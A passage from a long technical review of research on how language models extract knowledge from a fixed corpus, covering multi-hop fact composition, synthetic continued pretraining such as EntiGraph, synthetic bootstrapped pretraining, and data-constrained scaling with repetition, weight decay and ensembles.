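facts. A network that joins facts needs one copy of the basic facts in its lower layers, where it finds Hay, and another in its upper layers, where it finds Hay's birthplace. That is at most 2N. With φ at 7.2, memorising takes 8.2N, about four times as much. As Varma and colleagues argued for arithmetic, training then favours the more efficient method, and a higher ratio increases the advantage. When Wang and colleagues raised φ to 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent on the held-out joined facts before it had even finished learning its training data. Using more entities at the same ratio made no real difference.

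These ratios are very high. Each basic fact in the larger group can be followed by about 19 others from that group, so at a ratio of 7.2 the network trained on about 38 per cent of the possible combinations and worked out the rest. At a ratio of 18, it trained on about 95 per cent. Ordinary text is unlikely to spell out so many of the connections among its facts.

The two copies also explain why networks fail to join facts they have seen only on their own. Storing a fact in the upper layers doesn't improve a network's performance during training unless some joined example needs it there. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the problem lies in the second lookup. In terms of the example, their network eventually learned to join the facts about Russ and Hay when only the marriage was missing from the combined examples, but it always failed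 when the birthplace was missing.

When the network answers a single question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers find the city and the upper layers only convert it into the output. A simple linear formula reproduces this conversion almost perfectly. So the upper layers learn to output "Showing" without learning to find it from Hay.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their parameters with the lower four, in effect running the same layers twice. The network can then use a fact it learned in isolation for both lookups. With this change, it could join facts whether or not they had appeared in combinations before, and the researchers report that the method also works on natural language. The corpus already contained enough information, but the network's design had kept the network from using it. The researchers knew what kind of question the network would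 face when they made the change, but they added no facts or examples.

With a standard design, adding more examples of joined facts doesn't solve the problem. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of the people, they added text that joined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, and they tried nine formats for it. For everyone else, the text gave only separate facts. Without the added text, the models correctly answered about 97 per cent of questions about a single fact for this second group, and about 1 per cent of questions that required joining two facts. None of the nine formats raised the score on the joined questions above 2 per cent.

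In the main experiment, the best score on questions about people whose facts the training text had joined was 76 per cent. Much of that may be recall of the joined statements. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people and not a general way of joining facts. Scores on questions that required three facts stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone.

It is less clear that large models trained on real text work in such neat stages. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the answer to a two-hop question is often detectable in earlier layers than the intermediate name, as if the model had recalled the answer directly. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) nevertheless treats the limited number of layers as the main limit on reasoning without written steps. It describes a modification that lets lower layers reuse results from higher ones and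 substantially improves accuracy on questions of this kind.

### Comparing facts

For some connections, a network can look up the facts at the same time instead of one after another. To determine which of two people is older, for example, it can retrieve both ages from the same layers and then compare them, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues trained a network on such comparisons and again saw a long delay, but this time it also learned to compare entities whose facts it had seen only individually.

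They then made the task much harder by removing some entities' values from the training data. The network saw only a sample of comparisons between these entities and others. Suppose Ann's and Cy's ages are missing, but the data say that Ann is younger than Bo, Cy is older than Di, and Bo and Di are both 40. Ann must then be younger than Cy. The test questions required chains like this one, and the facts about useful intermediate people, such as Bo and Di, were mixed in with thousands of irrelevant facts.

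The trained network got 99.3 per cent of these questions right, where guessing would get 33.3 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of the time, scored at most 37.3 per cent with the facts in their prompts. When the researchers examined their network, they found that it had inferred most of the missing values, which the training data never stated.

This result resembles that of the Paris experiment and probably has the same cause, since one correct value for Ann improves the prediction of every comparison that involves her. But this network started with random parameters, so it had no knowledge from elsewhere. Among the experiments on joining facts, this is the clearest case of a network deriving many unstated facts from a fixed corpus. However, the corpus described an artificial world without errors, and the network was useful for nothing else.

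### Many authors who each know a little

A real corpus has many authors, none of whom knows everything in it, so a model that combined their knowledge could outperform every one of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how this happens by fine-tuning existing small models on text generated by simulated experts writing about a fictional world. All the names were invented, so the models could not have learned the facts in earlier training.

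A model can outperform the experts it learns from by cancelling out their mistakes. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. On any one question, about 20 gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was usually the most common. A model trained on their writing was right more than 80 per cent of the time when it gave its most probable answer, but did little better than a single expert when it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities.

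This fails if most people share the same misconception. A model can still do well if experts write mainly about what they know, because correct statements then outnumber mistaken ones. In one set of experiments, each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, but the model became nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

For these gains, the model only had to absorb correct answers that some expert had already written down, so they don't involve connections in the sense used here. The harder case is a two-hop question where one expert knows the first fact and a different expert knows the second. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 joined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The model scored 34 per cent on questions that needed facts from two different experts.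 Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most frequent answer of the right type, would have scored 20 per cent.

Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added joined examples, but each expert could supply only a limited number. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised accuracy to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the steps raised it to over 60 per cent. Once the model writes the intermediate name, it needs only a fact that one of the experts stated.

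### How many facts can current models join at once?

Tests with real facts can easily exaggerate a model's ability to join facts it learned separately. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may correctly answer "the United States" merely because her name and that country often appear in the same texts. The researchers therefore excluded questions where the starting point and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

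*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested how well three recent families of large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) can connect facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The questions used facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the models could recall each fact separately.

| Where the models had to find the facts | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| In memory only | 37 to 64% when joining two facts; at most 12% from four facts on |
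| In the prompt, under invented names | At least 94% when joining up to three facts; at six, 29% for Kimi and chance level for the others |
| In the prompt, under real names | 36 to 71% when joining six facts |

These models join two facts from memory about half the time and nearly always fail to join four. They do far better when they are given the facts to read. In another of the paper's tests, on artificial networks of points, the same three models named a neighbour of the starting point almost every time, but named a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern, so size doesn't remove the difficulty.

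Models have to learn to join facts even when the facts are in the prompt, and they seem to need a great deal of text to do so. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models trained from scratch on a very simple task, in which the prompt links one person to another and the model has to give the second person's year of birth. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Even transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. A model trained only on a small corpus would probably lack this skill unless the corpus were designed to teach it.

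### Turning what a model can infer from a prompt into training data

In-context learning is when a model uses examples or explanations in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Lampinen and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information both ways. On Barrington and the other invented celebrities, the model scored close to zero after fine-tuning but was almost perfect when the whole data set was in the prompt.

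Their most elaborate test used 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects. They kept real-world relationships but replaced the words with nonsense, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". If one article says that gruds are abmes and another says that abmes are rony, the model should conclude that gruds are rony. In-context learning again did better than fine-tuning overall, though by a smaller margin than in the celebrity test.

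One possible remedy is to have a model write down what it can infer from a text in its prompt, then add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Lampinen and colleagues had a model reword and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole data set together with one document at a time, and asked it to write inferences linking that document to the rest. After fine-tuning on the original text and these additions, the model did about as well on the reversed celebrity facts as it had with everything in the prompt, and often did better on the nonsense articles.

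The remedy works because the enlarged training data include a written statement of the connection between gruds and rony, so training no longer has to build that difficult lookup into the network. But neither the prompt nor the additional statements helped much when the articles contained only one fact about a kind of animal, which was the larger group it belonged to.

The nonsense words make it unlikely that new facts leaked in from outside. But the model had already learned to draw inferences in its earlier training on an enormous body of text, and the researchers' instructions included examples of how to reword and reverse a sentence. The result shows that a capable model can get more out of a small corpus by writing down what follows from it, but not that a model could learn to do this from the small corpus alone.

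The method also depends on having the right documents in the prompt together. Lampinen and colleagues found that longer prompts caused interference, and for their largest data sets they used only an eighth of the documents to test in-context learning. If a corpus is too large for one prompt, a person or a program has to choose which documents to include together.

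## A small corpus rewritten so that its connections are spelled out

Lampinen and colleagues got more out of small sets of invented facts by having a model write down what followed from them and then training on the result. Others have tried this on a library of real articles and short books, and on billions of words of web pages. In both cases the source text stays fixed, but the training text grows many times over. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data, and it often comes from a stronger teacher model.

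*Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2025) starts from the observation that a language model must be trained on hundreds or thousands of different statements of a fact to learn it. Popular subjects supply this variety. Linear algebra, for example, appears in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and computer programs. But if a new branch of mathematics exists only in a few textbooks, most of its facts appear only once or twice in the training data. The researchers tested whether a teacher model could supply the missing variety.

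### How EntiGraph works

Their method, EntiGraph, works on one document at a time. A teacher first reads the document and lists its entities, meaning the people, things and ideas that matter in it. The list for a magazine article about dentistry by David Plotz included dentists, checkups, fluoride and enamel. A program then picks two or three entities, and the teacher, with the document in its prompt, writes a passage about how they relate to one another in that document. After many rounds of this, the learner trains on the passages.

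The choice of entities keeps the passages different from one another. A model that repeatedly rewrites the same article tends to produce much the same text, but a passage about fluoride and enamel has to cover somewhat different material from one about dentists and checkups. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to choose from.

The corpus contained 265 articles and short books, mostly science fiction and journalism, from a reading test called QuALITY. It totaled 1.3 million tokens, or about a million words. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about these texts, 350 for every token of the original. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters then trained on the synthetic text twice, along with some general text to help it retain what it had already learned. It did not train on the original texts.

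### What the learner gained

QuALITY has 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, 10 to 20 about each text. The researchers added the text's title and author to each question so that a model could tell which text it referred to. They then tested the models from memory, and some also with access to the library.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with access to the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no further training | 39.5% | 60.4% |
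| Llama 3 trained on the original texts | 38.2% | not reported |
| Llama 3 trained on the EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Training on the original texts made Llama 3 slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of text may have damaged the model's general command of English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it.

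They also had a model paraphrase every text repeatedly at three levels of difficulty. Accuracy rose much more slowly with these paraphrases than with EntiGraph. The gap was already clear at 38 million tokens, where they stopped, so adding more text about the same books is not enough. Yang and colleagues report that earlier researchers saw no consistent improvement when they trained Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles.

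With EntiGraph, each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens. The gain had not stopped by then, but repeating it would require the teacher model to generate another 455 million tokens.

The right-hand column of the table provides a comparison for the gain. For the Llama models, a search program looked up passages from the library and placed them in the prompt. This raised the untrained model's score by 20.9 points. EntiGraph training raised it by 16.7 points, 80 per cent as much, without access to the library. The search program found the right text for more than 99 per cent of the questions, so poor searching doesn't explain why the two gains are so close.

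However, the 80 per cent is a share of what a weak model gets from the books. GPT-4 answered 86.1 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the whole relevant text in its prompt, while the weak model reached only 62.6 per cent even when it was trained on the material and could also look things up. The books therefore contain a good deal that the weak model did not extract.

Much of the improvement probably comes from the system absorbing the texts better rather than from making new connections. Each question concerns a single text, and a careful reader of that text can answer it. Some questions require combining information from different pages, but the overall score doesn't separate these from questions that require only recall.

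The model's abilities after further training to follow instructions provide slightly more direct evidence. When the researchers asked it to compare Plotz's article on dentistry with his discussion of the film *Fight Club*, it did so from memory, although no synthetic passage had dealt with two articles together. This is one example, and they concede that it is artificial. They also asked for summaries of the texts from memory and had GPT-4 count the claims in each summary. Longer summaries by the EntiGraph model contained more of the important points and only a few more errors, while longer summaries by a model trained on the original texts mostly added errors.

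### A graph of stated and unstated relations

If the teacher keeps to the source, EntiGraph helps without adding new facts. The researchers explain this by the two-hop problem, in which a model may learn how A relates to B and how B relates to C without learning how A relates to C, unless a passage states it outright.

They turned this explanation into a mathematical model. Entities are points, and an arrow runs from x to y if the source states how x relates to y. The learner only memorises the arrows it sees. Its accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs of entities for which it has an arrow. At each step, a program picks an ordered pair (x, y) at random and looks for the shortest route from x to y along the arrows in the source. If there is one, the learner receives an arrow from x to every later entity on the route, including y.

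A small case can be worked by hand. In a short story, a storm destroys a bridge, the broken bridge delays a doctor, and the delay costs a patient's life. Elsewhere in the story, a letter reveals an inheritance. That gives six entities and four arrows:

storm → bridge → doctor → patient

letter → inheritance

Six entities make 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, so the learner starts with 4 of them, or 13 per cent. Suppose the program picks (storm, patient). The route passes through the bridge and the doctor, so the learner gains two arrows, storm → doctor and storm → patient. The learner now has a statement found nowhere in the story, that the storm contributed to the patient's death. If the program later picks (bridge, patient), the learner gains bridge → patient, for a total of seven arrows.

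The system can then go no further, because no route leads from the patient back to the storm, or from the storm to the letter. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 7 out of 30, or 23 per cent.

The same example gives the growth curve. The arrow storm → doctor appears as soon as the program picks either (storm, doctor) or (storm, patient), which has a chance of 2 in 30 at each step. The other two missing arrows each depend on a single pair, so each has a chance of 1 in 30. After t steps, the expected number of arrows is

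4 + [1 − (28/30)^t] + 2 × [1 − (29/30)^t].

That comes to about 5.1 arrows after 10 steps, 6.2 after 30 and 6.9 after 100. The easy connection usually comes early, and the harder ones take longer.

For a large random graph, Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula of the same shape:

accuracy ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t].

Here p is the share of pairs that the source links directly, and C is the share that synthesis can eventually add. The missing arrows fall into groups. Group k makes up a share μ(k) of the missing arrows, and each arrow in it has a chance a_k of appearing at any one step. In the story, p is 4/30 and C is 3/30. One third of the missing arrows have a 2/30 chance of appearing at each step, and the other two thirds have a 1/30 chance. In a larger graph, the curve first rises in a straight line, then gains roughly the same amount each time the synthetic text doubles,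 and finally levels off.

### Where the graph model puts the ceiling

The height at which the curve levels off depends on how densely the source connects its entities. Suppose each entity has λ outgoing arrows on average, placed at random. Let ρ be the chance that the routes leading out of an entity die out after reaching only a few others. This happens only if the routes from every entity it points to also die out, which leads to the equation

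ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)),

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. For a typical pair (x, y) to be connected, the routes out of x must not die out, and neither must the routes into y when followed backwards. Each of these has a chance of 1 − ρ, so the share of pairs that can be connected is about

C = (1 − ρ)².

| Average outgoing arrows per entity | Share of pairs that synthesis can eventually connect |
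|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 88% |

A small increase in the number of stated relations can therefore greatly increase the number that follow from them. With 1,000 entities and two arrows each, the source contains about 2,000 stated relations, or 0.2 per cent of the 999,000 possible. At most about 634,000 relations follow from these, more than 300 times as many.

The 634,000 figure is an upper limit on how many relations could be stated, and most of them wouldn't be worth knowing. The model counts every arrow as equally valuable and assumes that relations can always be chained. In the story they can, because causes carry over from one event to the next. But if Ann lives beside Bo and Bo once sold a car to Cy, hardly anything follows about Ann and Cy. Routes in a graph of this size are also typically about ten arrows long, and a real teacher would have to follow all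 ten without a mistake.

The formula's close fit to the measured scores is fairly weak support for it, because a sum of many such terms with adjustable rates can fit almost any curve that rises ever more slowly. The scores also showed no plateau up to 455 million tokens, so this experiment did not confirm the predicted ceiling.

The graph model also idealises the teacher, which only follows arrows already in the source. The ceiling therefore depends on the source alone, as the data processing inequality would suggest. A real teacher such as GPT-4 can add outside information from its own training data.

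### How much the teacher contributes

GPT-4 answered 51.3 per cent of the questions from memory, and the learner trained on its passages answered 56.2 per cent. The learner could not have overtaken GPT-4 by copying what GPT-4 already remembered about the books, so the passages must have carried over information from the books themselves.

But GPT-4 also has much better reading comprehension than Llama 3, as their scores with access to the texts show. A passage GPT-4 writes about two characters may include an inference that Llama 3 would have missed, so that Llama 3 only has to learn the conclusion. This remains possible even though Llama 3, after training, outscores GPT-4 when both answer from memory.

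The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a much weaker teacher, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as the learner. With the 334 million tokens it wrote, scores were lower at every size than with GPT-4's text, but they rose at the same rate with each doubling. The researchers conclude that EntiGraph teaches the contents of the books and does not merely pass on a powerful teacher's abilities.

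This is the most important check in the study, because it shows that the learner can go on improving with a teacher of about its own size. The teacher's quality still matters, since GPT-4's text helped more at every size. The weaker teacher had also received outside training in following instructions, which it needed to carry out the method's two steps, and people wrote those instructions.

A teacher can also add false claims. The researchers checked 150 randomly chosen sentences from the GPT-4 text by hand. About half were subjective and couldn't be checked, and almost all the others were factual. The researchers attribute this accuracy partly to the simplicity of the articles, and warn that a teacher might invent more when the source is harder, such as a difficult research paper. Unfortunately, research papers are also where unstated connections would be most valuable.

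*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral thesis that covers this work and its sequel, describes the use of GPT-4 as deliberate distillation, or training one model on the output of a stronger one. A strong teacher was acceptable because the aim was to find out whether synthetic text could make a small corpus easier to learn from. It would not have been acceptable in a test of whether a model can improve on its own.

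The thesis also includes an experiment in which training on about 1,000 carefully chosen questions with worked reasoning was enough to turn an existing language model into a competitive reasoning model. Yang argues that nobody could learn mathematics from 1,000 questions, so the model must already have had the ability from its earlier training. EntiGraph's results also depend on earlier training. Before Llama 3 was trained on the synthetic passages, it had been trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, more than ten million times the size of the library. Its English, common sense and ability to reason through a multiple-choice question came from that earlier training.

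### Training the corpus's own writer

In the sequel, *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do without a teacher. They train a model from scratch on a fixed collection of web pages, and the model that writes the synthetic text must also be trained on that collection.

These methods rely on relations between whole documents. A scientific paper and a program that implements its method have a lot in common, as do a novel and the screenplay based on it. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly reward the model for learning how documents are related.

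The method begins with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. The method can then compare these lists to search hundreds of millions of documents quickly and keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

Next, the researchers take a model that has already trained on the collection and train it further on these pairs. Given the first document d₁, it learns to write the second, d₂. In symbols, the training maximises

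Σ log p(d₂ | d₁),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The result is called a synthesiser. Because one document can have several partners, the synthesiser can't simply learn a single right answer for each, and this encourages it to write varied text.

Finally, the synthesiser receives random documents from the collection and writes a new companion document for each. A fresh model then trains on the original and new documents together.

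The synthesiser learns from the examples in the collection what a related document looks like, so this procedure, unlike EntiGraph, needs no instructions about what to write.

### How much the synthesiser recovers

The researchers tested the method on models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, using text from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. They started from a version without duplicates, cleaned it, and removed every document longer than 4,096 tokens so that two would always fit in the synthesiser's prompt (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, an earlier version of the same paper). This left 582 million documents with 482 billion tokens, from which they drew smaller collections at random.

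In the smaller experiment, the original text contained 10 billion unique tokens, and the model trained on 200 billion in total. In the larger ones, the original text contained 50 billion, and the model trained on 1 trillion. The baseline reached these totals by repeating the original text 20 times. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model, which they call the oracle, on far more real text. In the smaller experiment, the oracle had 200 billion unique tokens, 20 times as many as the baseline.

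All the models in each experiment trained on the same total number of tokens. The table shows their average accuracy on six sets of questions about science, common sense and general knowledge.

| Experiment | Repeated text | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 42% |
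| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29% | 1.32 points | 2.26 points | 58% |

The synthetic text improved the average every time, without a stronger teacher. In the smaller experiment, the model was at first worse than the baseline, presumably because synthetic text is lower quality than real text. It overtook the baseline once repeating the same pages had almost stopped helping.

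Real documents made up most of the training data. Of the 200 billion tokens in the smaller experiment, 75 billion were synthetic, and the rest were the original collection repeated 12.5 times. In the larger experiments, 125 billion of the trillion tokens were synthetic for the smaller model and 250 billion for the larger one. The researchers chose these amounts after trying several, and they used each synthetic document at most once.

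According to the paper's summary, the best result was up to 60 per cent of the improvement from 20 times as much unique data. But the 58 per cent result comes from the trillion-token experiments, where the oracle had only about ten times as much unique data: 482 billion tokens against 50 billion. This was all the text the researchers had. To justify repeating it instead of using a trillion different tokens, they trained one model on 400 billion different tokens and another on 200 billion used twice, and the two performed almost identically. Repeating text once therefore seems to do little harm, and a full trillion different tokens might not have changed the result much.

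It is also too early to conclude that larger models recover a larger share. The rise from 48 to 58 per cent depends heavily on one of the six tests, WebQuestions, where the 6-billion-parameter model gained 3.79 points. Without that test, the shares would be 45 per cent for the smaller model and 49 per cent for the larger. In both trillion-token experiments, synthetic text gave better scores than the oracle on two of the six tests. I see no obvious reason why it should be better than ten times as much real text, so differences of a few tenths of a point on a single test are probably noise.

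The results are less favourable when measured by perplexity, a version of the loss for which lower is better. Yang writes in the thesis that the method improves perplexity and closes up to 60 per cent of the gap to the oracle, but the 58 per cent is for answering questions. In the three experiments, the method closed 52, 17 and 29 per cent of the perplexity gap on general web text, and 46, 14 and 24 per cent on passages from stories. It did better on a set of exam questions with their answers, where the larger model closed 62 per cent of the gap.

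The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the synthesiser and generate up to 250 billion tokens with it. It matches only the number of tokens in the final training run. This matters little when text is the scarce resource, as it is with a fixed corpus. Someone with plenty of text and limited computing power would have less reason to use the method.

### What the synthetic documents contain

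One of the original pages is a forum discussion about coffee houses in San Diego. A contributor praises one café highly and says another, Café Lestat, has good beans but average staff who don't know how to make an excellent espresso. The synthesiser turned this page into a general essay on espresso machines and beans. Another attempt produced an enthusiastic article that compares San Diego's coffee with New York's and calls the staff at Café Lestat amazing.

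Neither text is a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues suggest that the synthesiser first identifies the underlying concept, such as good coffee in San Diego, and then writes something new about it. They express this as a formula. If two documents d₁ and d₂ both arise from a concept c, then

p(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ p(d₂ | c) p(c | d₁) dc.

To predict the second document well, the synthesiser has to estimate which concept is behind the first, then use what it has learned about documents on that concept. Ordinary training on one document at a time does not explicitly require this. Adding the synthetic documents to the training data passes on what the synthesiser learned from the pairs.

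The explanation is plausible, but the formula assumes that two paired documents have nothing in common beyond their concept. It also describes an ideal synthesiser, and the researchers do not claim that it shows what happens inside the network. Part of the gain may arise simply because new sentences on familiar subjects are more useful than a twentieth reading of the old ones.

The coffee article also shows that synthesised text can be related to its source without being true. It reverses the original judgement of Café Lestat and adds claims of its own, including that San Diego has just under 100 coffee shops. Some of the synthesiser's output therefore contradicts the source page rather than spelling out a connection.

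The researchers used automated checks to estimate how often this kind of thing happens.

| Source of the documents | Contain a factual error | Unrelated to the original page |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesiser in the 200-billion-token experiment | 15.1% | 25.6% |
| 3-billion-parameter synthesiser, trillion-token experiment | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 6-billion-parameter synthesiser, trillion-token experiment | 6.5% | 6.0% |
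| Real web pages | 1.8% | not applicable |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the synthetic documents were near copies of the originals. Larger synthesisers trained on more text made fewer errors, but errors were still more than three times as common in the best one's output as in the real pages. The models improved anyway, perhaps because most of the synthetic text was sound and real pages still made up most of the mixture. The experiments used only one round of synthesis, so they don't show what would happen if the improved model became the next synthesiser. Repeated rounds would risk model collapse.

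### What still came from outside

The experiments had no teacher, but they were not completely closed, because the embedding model that found the related pairs, Qwen3-0.6B-Embedding, had been trained on other data. It wrote none of the text, and the synthesiser needed only a rough measure of whether two documents were related. But that measure determined which connections the synthesiser could learn from. Yang and colleagues say that an ideal version would find the pairs using the pretrained model's own internal representations, as other researchers have done on a much smaller scale.

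Choosing pairs by similarity avoids the impossible task of comparing every pair of documents in detail, and similar documents usually do have something in common. But it also limits what the method can find. Two documents from distant fields may together imply something important while sharing hardly any vocabulary, and a search for near neighbours will tend to miss them. EntiGraph is more restricted still, because it relates only entities in the same document. Neither experiment tested whether the synthetic text contained a valuable conclusion that no single source document had stated.

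Yang and colleagues attribute the success of synthetic text largely to a weakness of transformers. A network that could learn how two documents relate from those documents alone would not need a third to spell it out. The failure to reverse a learned fact is an example of the same weakness. If this explanation is right, a better architecture might get the same benefit from the original corpus without synthetic text. Small transformers became able to join facts they had learned separately when they were changed to use the same layers twice, which supports this possibility.

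The method also needs a large corpus. Even the smaller collection contained 10 billion tokens, more than 7,000 times the size of the EntiGraph library. The researchers say the method can't be scaled down, because a small model trained on too little text may write incoherently, and its output would then be useless for training. EntiGraph can start from 1.3 million tokens only because its teacher model had already been trained on other text.

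## Larger networks trained many times over on the same text

Another approach is to leave the corpus unchanged and train a larger network on it many times. Most of these experiments start from random parameters and use no outside teacher, so they come closer than the rewriting experiments to testing a learner that has only its corpus.

### What repeated text is worth

Developers trained most early large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against using any text twice. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much models gain from training on repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs.

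They assumed that each repetition of a text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Suppose the corpus has U tokens and the network repeats it R times after the first pass. The training is then worth as much as a single pass over

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

tokens of new text. The constant R* sets how slowly repetition loses its value, and the training runs put it at about 15. With that value, each repetition is worth about 6 per cent less than the last. Four epochs are three repetitions, so

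D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15))] ≈ 3.7U.

| Epochs | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × the corpus |
| 4 | 3.7 × |
| 16 | 10.5 × |
| 40 | 14.9 × |
| Unlimited | 16 × |

A direct comparison supports the figure for four epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

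A single pass through a text, or epoch, leaves much of its information unused. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal network for one epoch has about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by increasing both the parameters and the epochs 20 to 60 times, though this took about 7,000 times as much computation.

In the formula, the loss can only fall, but in the experiments it eventually rose again if the network was too large or trained for too long. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and expected that suitable regularisation could prevent the rise.

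The value of repetition may also depend on the kind of network. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which learn to restore missing or corrupted text. It reports that diffusion models perform better when data are scarce.

### Much stronger weight decay

Two years later, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) took up the suggestion about regularisation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, they asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could become with unlimited computation.

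The usual methods, tried first, had the same limits. Too many epochs made a network with 300 million parameters worse, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss these methods could reach was 3.75. On the usual scale for language models, that means the network typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 43.

They then adjusted the weight decay, the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) and the number of epochs together for each network size. The largest networks needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With these settings, larger networks were always better, and the loss closely followed

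loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the network therefore removes about half of the remaining excess over 3.43. For 1.4 billion parameters, the formula gives about 3.47, so an infinitely large network would be only slightly better.

This reverses part of the earlier advice from Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended spending extra computation more on epochs than on parameters because additional parameters lost their value sooner. With strong weight decay, adding parameters keeps helping, while the best number of epochs is quite small. Kim and colleagues settled on 16 epochs for their two smaller networks and 8 for the two larger ones.

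### Several networks instead of one

Another method, ensembling, got past the limit of 3.43. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. The networks can have the same design and train on the same text, as long as they start from different random parameters or read the text in a different order. An ensemble of three networks with 300 million parameters each did better than the formula predicts for a single network of any size.

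Kim and colleagues cite a theory that would explain this. Suppose the data contain several clues to an answer, and one clue is usually enough. A single network tends to learn one of them and, because it can already get most answers right, learns little from the others. Different networks happen to learn different clues, so together they use more of the data. The theory also fits the finding that large ensembles worked better when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, even though this made each member worse on its own.

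The researchers express the gains as data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Data efficiency | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One network with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 × | Trained and tested |
| One such network of unlimited size | 2.29 × | Extrapolated |
| Five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 × | Trained and tested |
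| Unlimited networks of unlimited size | 5.17 × | Extrapolated |

The highest figure corresponds to a loss of 3.17, or a typical probability of about 1 in 24 for the correct token. It depends on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large ones, so 3.75 is the safer figure. These gains are over a baseline that had already repeated the text as often as was useful. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the advantage stays about the same as the corpus grows.

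An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member must process every prompt. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks write synthetic text, then trained one new network on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The new network was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 per cent of its advantage.

More surprisingly, a new network also improved when its teacher was a single network of the same size, outperforming the teacher and matching the 3.43 limit. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the teacher had extracted only part of the information in the corpus, and the new network trained on the corpus as well. According to one theory, the new network combines the features the teacher learned with those it learns on its own.

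The improvements carried over to short tests of science and common sense, where the best ensemble scored 9 per cent higher than the best network trained without strong regularisation. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before running these tests, so they cannot have tuned the methods to the tests.

They also report a much larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5-fold, from further training an existing Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three sets of mathematics questions, while one model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2. But processing less text per training step had already raised the smaller experiment's score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The model with 73 billion tokens trained without that change, so the 17.5-fold figure overstates what repetition and ensembles contributed.

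### The NanoGPT Slowrun

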